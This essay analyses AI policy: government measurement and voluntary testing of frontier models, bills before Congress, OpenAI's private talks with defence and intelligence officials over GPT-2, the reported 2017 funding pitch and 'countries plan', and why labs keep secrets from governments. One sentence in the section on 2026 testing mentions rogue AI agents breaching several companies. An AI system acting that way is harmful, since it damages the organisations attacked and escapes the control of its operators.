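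### Objections to relying on measurement

Measurement is better at tracking known dangers than at discovering new ones, because a test usually finds only what its designers thought to look for. In 2019, OpenAI warned of malicious uses it could not yet anticipate. In *Import AI 375*, a June 2024 issue of his newsletter, Clark judged that the most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade content that people produced to make money online. OpenAI had not listed this use, and an agency measuring the credibility of fake news would not have found it. Records of actual harm and counts of AI use can reveal problems that nobody predicted, but only after those problems have begun, when it may be too late to withdraw a model that anyone can download.

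Critics can also object that measurement may take the place of regulation. A company that wants to avoid binding rules has good reason to support measurement, which alone does not oblige it to change anything. Whittlestone and Clark presented measurement as a way to intervene earlier and with "a lighter touch than regulation", but they also argued that regulators need it. An official cannot enforce a limit on bias without an agreed test for bias, and has to keep testing because AI systems change after they go on sale. Measurement and regulation are compatible, but a government can still fund measurement and never regulate. Someone must also have the power and the duty to act on a bad result. In 2019 an agency could have found the full GPT-2 alarming and still had no means of delaying its release.

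A third difficulty is that the testers may depend on the companies they test. Clark told the Science Committee that government lacked technical experts, and that companies were cautious with officials partly because they feared a misunderstanding would lead to bad policy. He said he could be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products and so had no business for regulators to harm. That changed within a year, when OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as an online service.

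Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should build their own expertise, because companies might otherwise capture the standards and "mark their own work". Officials would then rely less on companies for knowledge, but they would still need permission to examine an unreleased model.

Companies can also try to influence the laws that govern testing. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He argued that it was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. It looked to him as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. The draft cannot prove Anthropic's motives, but it shows a developer helping to decide how much power its examiners should have.

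### Clark's second thoughts in 2024

In his 2024 essay, Clark criticized how OpenAI had handled GPT-2. He thought it had named the right misuses but had not run enough experiments to support each one. For example, it had warned that people would use the model to impersonate others but had not tested whether this worked. The comparison of synthetic and real news articles was an exception, and he thought it had helped.

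He had also become more sceptical about controlling AI. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost no more than $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 in 2024. On these figures, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, halving about every eight months. He concluded that nobody could have controlled models of that class for long.

Clark worried that whatever power governments receive today "represents the floor of their power in the future". He therefore increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, pause development worldwide or create new bureaucracies that companies would have to satisfy before releasing a model. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a cautionary example, since it appeared to have discouraged reactor construction.

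He still proposed that governments measure AI capabilities. He argued that people disagree about AI policy largely because they expect different rates of progress, so better information would be useful whichever forecast turned out to be right. He also conceded that governments might need to take significant regulatory action if AI kept improving as he expected, and AI has since improved a great deal.

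Clark's warning about lasting powers deserves some weight, although he worked for a company that would have needed one of the licences he doubted. But the warning applies poorly to measurement, because governments can give up bodies that gather information. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and the State Department's Global Engagement Center both closed. A measurement agency may be more likely to lose its funding than to become too powerful. It would still carry some risk by Clark's own standard. In 2021 he and Whittlestone had written that "information is power", and one of their stated aims was to give governments more influence over AI. Licensing would also be much easier to introduce once an agency had the tests.

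### Testing bodies and voluntary reviews since 2023

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in 2023. The American one is part of NIST, the agency Clark had suggested five years earlier. Both have since been renamed, Britain's as the AI Security Institute and the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release with the developers' agreement, which goes beyond the customer-level access Whittlestone and Clark had proposed.

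In 2026 the Trump administration created its own review by executive order. Companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, during a window of up to 30 days. The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking ability. This is far narrower than the 2021 design, which also covered bias, jobs and the spread of AI through the economy. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House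 did not publish the framework or its testing metrics.

OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review before releasing it. Astra was the first model the company had rated "critical" for cyber capability. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary but that "we of course did it." There is no public sign that officials reviewed GPT-2 before its release.

The administration has also asked companies to arrange some of the checking themselves. In September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the two sides set deadlines for four of the goals in the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*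 (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

An external auditor may be more independent than a company's own staff, but the company still chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

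### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

By early December, members had put forward three stronger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

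| Bill | Who would test | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

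None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from a single backer. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies may already treat the voluntary review as nearly mandatory, even though the government has no legal power to stop a release.

The SAFE AI Act would tie regulation to measurement most closely, by allowing CAISI to limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need an agreed way of measuring capabilities and a record of earlier results, which is much of what Clark asked for in 2019. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If training costs keep falling at the rate Clark estimated for GPT-2, a given model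 would cost about four-fifths less to train by then.

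## Private contact with defence and intelligence officials

Private contact is an exchange between a lab and officials that neither side makes public at the time. Outsiders usually learn what the lab claimed or what the officials asked for only if one side discloses it later or a reporter finds out. If a briefing left no transcript, nobody can compare it with other briefings the way they can compare Jack Clark's 2018 and 2019 testimony.

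A lab may privately contact defence and intelligence officials to learn about threats from people who track them, to influence what the state does with AI, or to raise money. The purpose affects how far officials can rely on what the lab tells them. A lab that wants to learn about threats has good reason to describe its model accurately, because a misleading description will bring useless advice, while a lab that wants money has reason to exaggerate its technology and what will happen if somebody else builds it first. One meeting can serve several purposes, and officials may not know which matters most to the lab.

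OpenAI disclosed in 2019 that it had talked to officials about threats, and Clark publicly argued that AI researchers should try to influence how militaries use AI. The accounts of OpenAI seeking government money appeared only in 2026 and concern events of 2017, before the lab had presented the first GPT.

Private meetings are common in this field and not necessarily improper. Even the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opened none of its meetings to the public in its first year and disclosed few details of them at the time, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. EPIC sued, and Law&Crime reported that the judge found Congress had imposed "Janus-like transparency obligations" on the commission, requiring it to release its past records and open its future meetings. Those duties applied to a formal body created by Congress, and no comparable rule required an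 official to announce a conversation with a company about its language model.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2019

In OpenAI's long report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues listed the sources the lab used to decide when to release each version. These included security experts, AI researchers, monitoring of internet forums, the lab's own tests of how the model could be misused, and "discussions with policymakers in defense and intelligence". The report mentions these discussions at the start of its passage on who might misuse the model, so their purpose was probably to learn about threats. This was a sensible use of private contact, because OpenAI could not observe state-backed groups itself.

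A separate passage describes OpenAI's wider consultations with researchers, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists who worked on disinformation and online abuse. It also mentions Clark's talk at the Global Engagement Center. The Center borrowed some of its staff from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so the talk may have been one of the discussions with defence and intelligence policymakers, or it may have been separate.

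The report is more informative about OpenAI's conversations with outside experts. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that six months of these conversations had strengthened their impression that the best platforms fight disinformation partly by analysing metadata. They reported no such lesson from the policymakers. "Policymaker" is also a vague term that could mean a senior official who sets strategy or an assistant who drafts it, and neither would necessarily know much about a particular foreign group's operations.

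| What OpenAI disclosed | What is not public |
|---|---|
| Discussions with defence and intelligence policymakers informed its release decisions | Which agencies and countries took part, when and how often they met, and what the officials advised |
| Clark spoke at the Global Engagement Center | The date, what he told the staff, and whether the Center did anything as a result |
| Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models | Which governments, which versions of GPT-2, for what purpose, and how OpenAI knew |

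The most important missing information is what the officials advised. Intelligence officials were among the few people who might have known about state activity that OpenAI could not detect by monitoring forums. If they had told OpenAI that they saw no foreign agency preparing to use GPT-2, that would have supported releasing the full model more strongly than the lack of plans on public forums did. It is also possible that they warned against release and OpenAI published the model anyway.

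In November, Solaiman and colleagues still wrote that states might be working on misuse unnoticed. This suggests the officials had not given OpenAI much reassurance, although they may have had little to tell it, or may have told it things it could not repeat. Nothing in the report indicates that the officials examined a withheld version of GPT-2, asked OpenAI to delay a release or offered it money.

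### Governments' trials of GPT-2

Solaiman and colleagues disclosed the trials in a single sentence, writing that they were "aware that several governments have experimented with GPT-2 and other language models". The sentence sounds ominous because it immediately follows a warning that states are harder to monitor than other potential misusers, but "experimented" could describe many activities. An agency might have tested whether its software could detect GPT-2's output, or whether the model could summarise documents or write propaganda in the style of a local newspaper.

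A government could run such trials without OpenAI's help by downloading each version of the model after its release, so the trials do not show that OpenAI had given an agency access to the versions it had withheld.

OpenAI had said that real misuse would change the timing of its releases, yet it released the full model on schedule. Presumably it either had looked at the governments' trials and found them harmless, or did not know enough about them to judge. If it did not know enough, its statement that it had found minimal evidence of misuse carries much less weight, because OpenAI would have known little more than that some of the most capable potential misusers were trying out the model.

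A government testing GPT-2 to defend itself could have given OpenAI valuable findings, as Cornell and the Middlebury Institute did. But a government interested in using the model for propaganda would have had every reason to present its interest as defensive, and OpenAI had little means of detecting this in a conversation.

### Clark's case for talking to militaries

Clark discussed militaries in his interview with 80,000 Hours on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2. He said that people in AI talked about militaries mainly in terms of what they did or did not want them to do with the technology. He was more interested in what would happen once a military had decided to use it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

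1. Militaries will eventually use advanced AI, whatever AI researchers think about it.
2. Researchers have ideas about safety that militaries should build into their systems.
3. A military is unlikely to take this advice from people who have never spoken to it, or who have treated it as an adversary.
4. Without the advice, militaries may field unsafe systems, and this could set off an arms race.

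Clark gave the example of a future in which the United States and China were both building "highly autonomous drone swarms in the South China Sea". He thought the result would be "uniquely destabilizing" if the militaries ignored the researchers' ideas about safety. He did not explain how, but two swarms that react to each other faster than their commanders can follow might turn a navigation error into an exchange of fire. Each side would then have a reason to give its machines even more freedom to act quickly.

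He also conceded the main objection, that if labs talk to militaries, "there's a lot of information that could leak over to them". He called this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. He thought the field was "potentially underinvesting" in such talks, but for an understandable reason.

The hazard is hard to avoid because the same facts are often useful for both safety and military advantage. If a lab told a navy how the lab's drone-coordination software tends to fail, the navy would learn which failures to guard against, but also that the software works well enough to be worth having. Similarly, a briefing on how foreign propagandists might use GPT-2 would give an intelligence agency ideas for its own operations.

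The additional hazard was probably small with GPT-2, because OpenAI had already published the paper, the samples and a list of the misuses it feared. Private talks are riskier when they cover things the lab has not published, such as how a larger model performs or what the lab expects to build next. A lab could limit itself to describing failures and ways to test for them. Even this advice has a military use, since commanders will deploy a weapon sooner and more widely if they trust it. Whether Clark's proposal reduces danger therefore depends on whether a reliable weapon that a military uses often is worse than an unreliable one that it uses cautiously.

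Clark's argument has another gap. In his South China Sea example, the danger comes from the interaction of two militaries, and an American lab that advises only the Pentagon can make only one of them safer. Talking to the Chinese military as well would address more of the danger, but the American government would consider the information hazard much worse. Clark said only that the field should try to talk about all the actors "inclusively", without saying which militaries a lab should meet or who should decide what it may tell them.

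The first step of the argument is also open to dispute. Some researchers think militaries will adopt AI more slowly, or accept stricter limits, if the people who understand the technology refuse to help. Clark warned that a "stigma" was already forming around what people in AI could acceptably say about such matters. The protest at Google the year before shows that refusing to help can have an effect, but a limited one.

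### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video with software. Analysts had been watching the footage themselves, but there was far more than they could get through. Google was one of the contractors. Its involvement became public in March 2018, and thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and some employees resigned.

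In June 2018 Google's management told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. The company also published AI principles, which said it would not design AI for weapons but could still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In his interview, Clark counted the opposition at Google, along with protests at Amazon and Microsoft over face recognition, among the most significant recent changes in AI policy. He said employees were realising "they are political agents" who could affect what legislators did.

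The Google protesters objected to supplying a military with a working system under contract. Clark was proposing conversations about safety, which a lab could have while refusing all military contracts, so the two positions are compatible in principle. But such conversations can lead to contracts, because officials who find a lab's advice useful may ask it to do the work, and the lab may come to want the income. Employees who hear about private talks cannot easily tell whether the lab will stop at giving advice. Many of Google's protesters had learned of Maven only after the work was under way.

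Maven continued with other contractors, which supports Clark's view that militaries will use AI even if some researchers refuse to take part. But within about three months the protesters got written limits on what Google would build. Clark could not promise that his approach would achieve anything as definite, and he admitted that militaries might not listen.

Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025. According to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now promoting AI products for defence and intelligence, despite opposition from critics and employee groups. The institute's Heidy Khlaaf considers some leading AI companies far too cavalier about using generative AI where mistakes are dangerous. Her criticism resembles Clark's concern in 2019, but the companies she describes already have close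 relations with the military. If she is right, regular contact has not been enough to make the companies insist on safety, perhaps because they now also have products to sell.

### The 2017 request for billions

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the investigation drew partly on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later founded their own AI companies. It describes two episodes involving governments, both of which predate GPT-2 and concern AGI.

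A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* describes a meeting between Altman and American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017, when he co-chaired OpenAI's board with Elon Musk. Altman warned them of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said that keeping up with it would take billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings. After one of them, he told an intelligence official that he would send evidence, but he never did.

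Other outlets retold the story but differed on who had checked the claim. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, writes that one official looked into it and decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes more broadly that intelligence officials found no evidence of the project. One official's check is weaker evidence than an agency's finding, so the narrower version is safer. Landymore also says the official concluded that Altman had made everything up. A failure to find evidence does not establish this, since Altman may have repeated a rumour that he believed.

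Altman told the reporters that he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. His answer leaves open whether he raised the subject or asked for money. The official who called the claim a sales pitch is anonymous in these accounts, and there is no public transcript of the meetings.

Emails from the same summer give some independent support for part of the story. OpenAI (2024) published them during a legal dispute with Musk to show that he had wanted the lab to become for-profit. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that the lab had to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. This would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware, and he called funding the biggest thing outside the lab's direct control.

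Nine days later Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and suggested that this was another reason to change course. Greg Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, in 2018 become a for-profit company that also worked on hardware, and then turn into a "Government project (when: ??)".

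The emails show that OpenAI's leaders badly needed capital, were worried about China and expected the state to become involved at some point. They do not show what Altman told intelligence officials, and the exchange about China was addressed to Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman's phrase could mean a government grant, a partnership or a state takeover. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them.

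They also help to separate what was sound in Altman's reported warning from what was not. China did have an ambitious and widely reported national plan for AI, covering farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance. A "Manhattan Project" implies something much more specific, a concentrated state effort to build AGI before anyone else. That claim would have justified spending billions of dollars quickly, but Altman reportedly offered no evidence for it. He had used the comparison before. In an email to Musk in May 2015, he asked whether his start-up incubator should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI".

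### The countries plan

In the second episode, also in 2017, Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body through which countries would cooperate on safety. Brockman reportedly suggested instead that OpenAI could make money by setting world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps in a bidding war. Staff called this the "countries plan". Hedley told *The New Yorker* that the premise amounted to asking, about a potentially very destructive technology, "what if we sold it to Putin?"

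Clark remembered the purpose similarly. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Clark said Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to fund OpenAI, because refusing would become "kind of dangerous".

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard problem in game theory in which each player does best by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The accounts of the plan give no figures, but a simple version with two countries shows how it could have worked. Let c be the cost of funding OpenAI, a the advantage of being the only country with access to its technology, and ℓ the loss from being the only country without it. If both countries have access, neither gains an advantage. With invented values of c = 1, a = 3 and ℓ = 5, in billions of dollars, the results for countries A and B are:

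| | B funds OpenAI | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A funds OpenAI | A: −1, B: −1 | A: 2, B: −5 |
| A does not | A: −5, B: 2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B pays, A loses 1 by paying and 5 by refusing. If B refuses, A gains 2 by paying and nothing by refusing. A should therefore pay in either case, and so should B. This holds whenever both a and ℓ are greater than c. When both pay, OpenAI receives two billion dollars, and each country ends up a billion dollars poorer than if both had refused, with no advantage over the other.

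The countries can avoid this outcome by agreeing that neither will pay, or by paying for a single project together. Hedley's proposal for international cooperation would have made such an agreement easier, so it was directly opposed to the plan. The plan also depended on governments believing that ℓ was large. This would have been difficult to argue in July 2017, when OpenAI had 55 employees and 600 graphics chips, while Sutskever estimated in his email that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000 chips. A lab in this position gains whenever a government becomes more afraid of being left behind, whether or not the fear is justified. The reported claim about a Chinese AGI programme would have encouraged this fear.

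*The New Yorker* based its account on several people involved and on documents from the time. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's executives grew more enthusiastic about the plan and discussed it with at least one potential donor. They abandoned it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. A junior researcher remembered thinking at a company meeting that the plan was "completely fucking insane". Hedley said that Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

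PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations". Brockman said he had not been serious.

Both sides accept that OpenAI's staff discussed how the lab might deal with several countries at once. They disagree about whether the aim was cooperation or competition, and about how far the idea went. Some witnesses have reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Clark works for Anthropic, one of its main competitors, and OpenAI for a time preferred other advice to Hedley's. But both gave their names, and their recollections agree with each other and, according to *The New Yorker*, with the documents. Employees would also be unlikely to consider resigning over a vague discussion of international cooperation. The evidence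 favours the view that senior people took the plan seriously for a short time. These accounts contain no report that OpenAI proposed the plan to a government.

*Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an interview with the two reporters, treats the plan as a national security concern, along with Altman's dealings in the Gulf. This is reasonable, because a bidding war could have given a hostile state access to whatever OpenAI built. OpenAI's staff stopped the plan, much as Google's staff had ended that company's part in Maven, and no official is reported to have played a role. AI researchers were scarce and hard to replace, which gave them leverage. But employees can only put pressure on plans they know about, and it is not clear how many people at OpenAI knew what Altman was telling intelligence officials.

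### Whether a request for money discredits a warning

An official who hears a warning from somebody who wants funding has to decide how much weight to give it. The rule for updating odds that applied to OpenAI's search for misuse applies here too:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | claim is true) / P(warning | claim is false)

A wish for money mainly raises the chance that people will sound the alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a crash programme to build AGI. A disinterested expert would warn of one 60% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it did not, so hearing the warning should raise the official's estimate to about 57%. Now suppose someone seeking billions of dollars would give the same warning 90% of the time if the programme existed and 60% of the time if it did not. Their warning should raise the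 estimate only to about 14%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a warning from someone who stands to gain from it still has some value if the speaker is even slightly more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false.

The follow-up to a warning can matter more than the warning itself. Suppose that a person who promises to send evidence does so half the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If no evidence arrives, the official's estimate that the claim is true should fall from 14% after the warning to about 8%. On these figures, Altman's reported failure to follow up would have left a careful official slightly less worried about a Chinese programme than if the two had never met.

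A motive to exaggerate is a reason to doubt someone's word, but not to doubt evidence that others can check. For example, in August 1939, before the original Manhattan Project began, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write the letter, which also suggested finding money for uranium research, the work he was doing himself. But the letter referred to published physics and to a fact that American officials could verify, that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Szilard's interest in funding was no reason to ignore this evidence.

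Even so, the letter had much better evidence about whether a bomb was possible than about what Germany would do. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme, but the American programme continued. A sincere warning supported by evidence can therefore still be wrong about a rival, and it may start a programme that continues after the reason for it has gone. If a government had given OpenAI billions of dollars in 2017 to match a Chinese project, it might also have found it hard to stop when no such project turned up.

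It also matters whether the speaker is in a position to know. Intelligence agencies are far better able than a small lab in San Francisco to find out what the Chinese state is doing. Altman's claim was useful to them at most as a tip, and an official did look into it. When OpenAI talked to officials about GPT-2, it was the better informed party, because it knew more than anyone else about its own model.

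OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was still easier to trust than the claim about China, because outsiders could check part of it against the published samples and the smaller versions, and the university partners could have contradicted it. The government measurement that OpenAI recommended would also have exposed any exaggeration. OpenAI was raising money in early 2019, but from private investors, and there is no public sign that it asked defence or intelligence officials to fund work on language models. The reports about 2017 are therefore poor evidence that the lab misled officials about GPT-2. An official who remembered the 2017 meetings might have had reason to be sceptical, but there is no evidence that the same people were involved both times.

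Officials have their own interests in such conversations. An agency that believes China has an AGI programme can ask Congress for a larger budget, so it may accept a warning about one too readily. The official who rejected the claim as a sales pitch did so despite this incentive and Altman's persuasion.

OpenAI's financial dealings with the American government are now larger and at least partly public. PC Gamer mentions a recent deal with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had talked to the government about federal loan guarantees for chip factories but had not formally applied for financing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). He denied seeking guarantees for the company's data centres. Because he disclosed the talks, people can consider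 OpenAI's possible gain when it warns that the United States is short of chips.

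## Secrecy and what governments could know

In 2019, a government that wanted to assess GPT-2 depended largely on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Labs have several reasons for keeping information about their models secret, and each reason justifies hiding different things from different people. When a lab calls something "sensitive", officials need to know which reason it means.

### Four reasons for keeping secrets

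- Preventing misuse: the lab hides whatever would help someone do harm, such as the model itself or instructions for building it. This reason lapses once others can do the same thing without the lab's help.
- Protecting commercial advantage: the lab hides its methods and plans from competitors, who may be quite harmless. This reason lasts as long as the lead is worth money.
- Guarding against theft: the lab hides how it stores its models and limits which employees can reach them. It can do this and still publish its results.
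- State classification: a government decides that disclosure would damage national security and forbids the people it has cleared to talk. A lab whose staff hold such clearances can no longer decide alone what to tell the public.

Preventing misuse is no reason to hide a danger from officials unless they might misuse or leak the information. Protecting a commercial advantage is a weak reason if officials can keep the information confidential. Fear of theft is a reason not to give them a copy of the model, but the lab can still tell them what the model does.

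### OpenAI's reasons in 2018 and 2019

Ten months before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The timing counts against the suspicion that OpenAI invented its caution to publicise GPT-2. But "security" in the Charter could refer to misuse, theft or both.

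The Charter does not give commercial advantage as a reason for secrecy, though another passage comes close. It says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab that believes this can regard protecting its lead as a safety measure. Its staff may then find it hard to tell whether they are keeping a secret for the public's benefit or the company's.

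OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could not apply this test without knowing how close other projects were, so secrecy among the labs would have made its promise harder to keep.

The commercial reasons for secrecy grew stronger in 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* contrasts these changes with the lab's original purpose of making its findings public and free of royalties. Microsoft got a promise of future profits but no seat on the non-profit's board, so it could not vote for more secrecy. Even without such a vote, OpenAI had reason to keep its methods secret, because it now had investors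 hoping for a return and would earn less from methods it gave away.

Karen Hao, the first journalist to profile OpenAI, spent three days inside the company that August. She described the visit in *New book 'Empire of AI' investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*, a 2025 PBS interview by Rogin and Mufson. Executives and employees insisted to her that they would be open and collaborative and had no commercial interest. She found them "very competitive" and "very secretive", and thought OpenAI must have a plan to sell something because it had taken Microsoft's money.

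Hao visited for only three days and gave this account while promoting a book that is sharply critical of OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote something similar in August 2019, explaining that comparing its progress with rivals' would mean discussing proprietary systems. That month it also released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with a long report on the risks. OpenAI could be open about a finished model while being secretive about the next one, which would have mattered more to a government trying to prepare.

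There is less public evidence about fear of theft. In 2017 Elon Musk warned colleagues that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Hao told PBS that Altman presents AGI as a race that China will win if an American company does not. A lab that fears theft has reason to guard its models closely, but it can also use that fear as a respectable reason to tell competitors nothing.

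There is no public sign that any government treated information about GPT-2 as classified. The defence and intelligence officials who talked to OpenAI may well have had classified information about foreign propagandists that they could not share.

On the whole, OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 looks more like an effort to prevent misuse than to protect a product. A lab worried only about competitors would have kept the GPT-2 paper private, since the paper gave them the general method and showed that it worked. OpenAI published its results and withheld the strongest model, which is roughly what a lab worried only about misuse would have done. It also withheld the training code, which fits either motive. The same motive cannot be assumed for OpenAI's unannounced work.

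### The argument about telling a government

The difficulty for a lab that discovers a danger in its own model can be set out in five steps:

1. A government can act against a danger only if it knows about it.
2. In 2019 the labs held most of the knowledge about what the newest models could do.
3. Governments therefore depended on the labs to tell them.
4. But telling a government may arm it, feed a race between states, lead to a leak or cost the lab its lead.
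5. A lab that wants to prevent harm may therefore cause some by speaking and some by keeping quiet.

The first step needs qualifying, because some defences work whatever a model can do, and because officials can know about a danger in more or less detail. More detail lets them do more, but it also makes disclosure riskier:

| What the lab discloses | What officials can do with it | Main danger of disclosing it |
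|---|---|---|
| That the model has a certain ability | Warn likely victims and pay for defences | Rivals learn that the goal is within reach |
| How well the model performs | Judge how urgent the danger is | Officials may want the ability for themselves |
| How the lab built the model | Estimate who else could build one | Anyone who obtains the details can copy it |
| The model itself | Check the lab's claims | Officials or thieves can use it at once |

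A lab can often give a useful warning without disclosing its methods or handing over the model. But such a warning is hard to verify, and officials who have heard exaggerated claims before may ignore it.

Labs knew more than governments about unreleased models, but intelligence agencies were more likely to know which foreign groups wanted such a tool. A lab that told officials nothing therefore lost the chance to learn from them.

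The fourth step combines four separate risks. The risk of arming a government depends on how soon it could get the same ability without the lab. If its own engineers could build the model in six months, the lab has given the government a six-month head start, which may matter a great deal during a war or an election.

A rival that discovers a secret arrangement between a lab and the American government may speed up its own work, which could start a race between states. Rivals also speed up in response to rumours, and silence leaves rumours uncorrected. In 2017, Altman reportedly warned of a secret Chinese AGI project, a claim that could have had this effect without any evidence behind it. Other countries may be less alarmed by a public statement they can check than by a secret they know only in part.

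The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of n people has an independent chance r of leaking a secret in a given year, then:

P(leak within a year) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% for 20 people and 87% for 200. A government can reduce this risk by telling fewer of its experts, but it will then probably make worse decisions about the secret information.

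Losing the lead differs from the other risks because the lab bears most of the cost. Suppose telling officials would prevent $100 million of harm to the public and cost the lab $10 million in lost business. Society would gain from disclosure. But if the lab weighs other people's losses at a twentieth of its own, it will value the benefit at $5 million and stay silent. A legal duty to disclose would solve this problem, but it would not stop a government from misusing or leaking what it learned.

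### Three ways of telling, and three test cases

A lab that finds a danger in its model can publish the finding, share it with a trusted third party, or tell officials in confidence. Publishing lets anyone check the claim and gives no single government an advantage, but attackers learn of the danger at the same time as defenders. A third party, such as a university or a specialist non-profit, can examine the model and pass on its conclusions without revealing the methods. This works only if the third party is competent, independent of the lab, and free to warn someone who can act. Officials can act fastest, but if the lab tells them in confidence, the public cannot tell whether they acted well or used the information for themselves.

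OpenAI combined all three with GPT-2. It publicly described what the model could do, let four universities study the withheld versions, and talked to defence and intelligence policymakers. Solaiman and colleagues add that reaching agreements took extensive negotiation, and that OpenAI gave some partners a "secure sampling interface" for generating text from the larger models. Such an interface reduces the risk of theft because the partner does not need a copy of the model.

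Telling officials about GPT-2 in confidence added little danger, because so much was already public. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. The more serious problem was that no official had the job of acting on a warning.

Suppose a lab in 2019 had trained a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in the software running hospitals and power stations. If the lab announced this publicly, attackers would have a strong reason to build a similar model before the flaws could be fixed. A university could confirm the danger but could not fix the software. The case for telling officials would be strong, because they could bring software makers together and warn hospitals quickly.

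Intelligence agencies use software flaws to spy, so they may prefer to leave some of them unfixed. A lab could limit this by reporting each flaw it finds to the company that makes the software as well as to the government, and by setting a date for publication, so that no agency could keep the flaw to itself for long.

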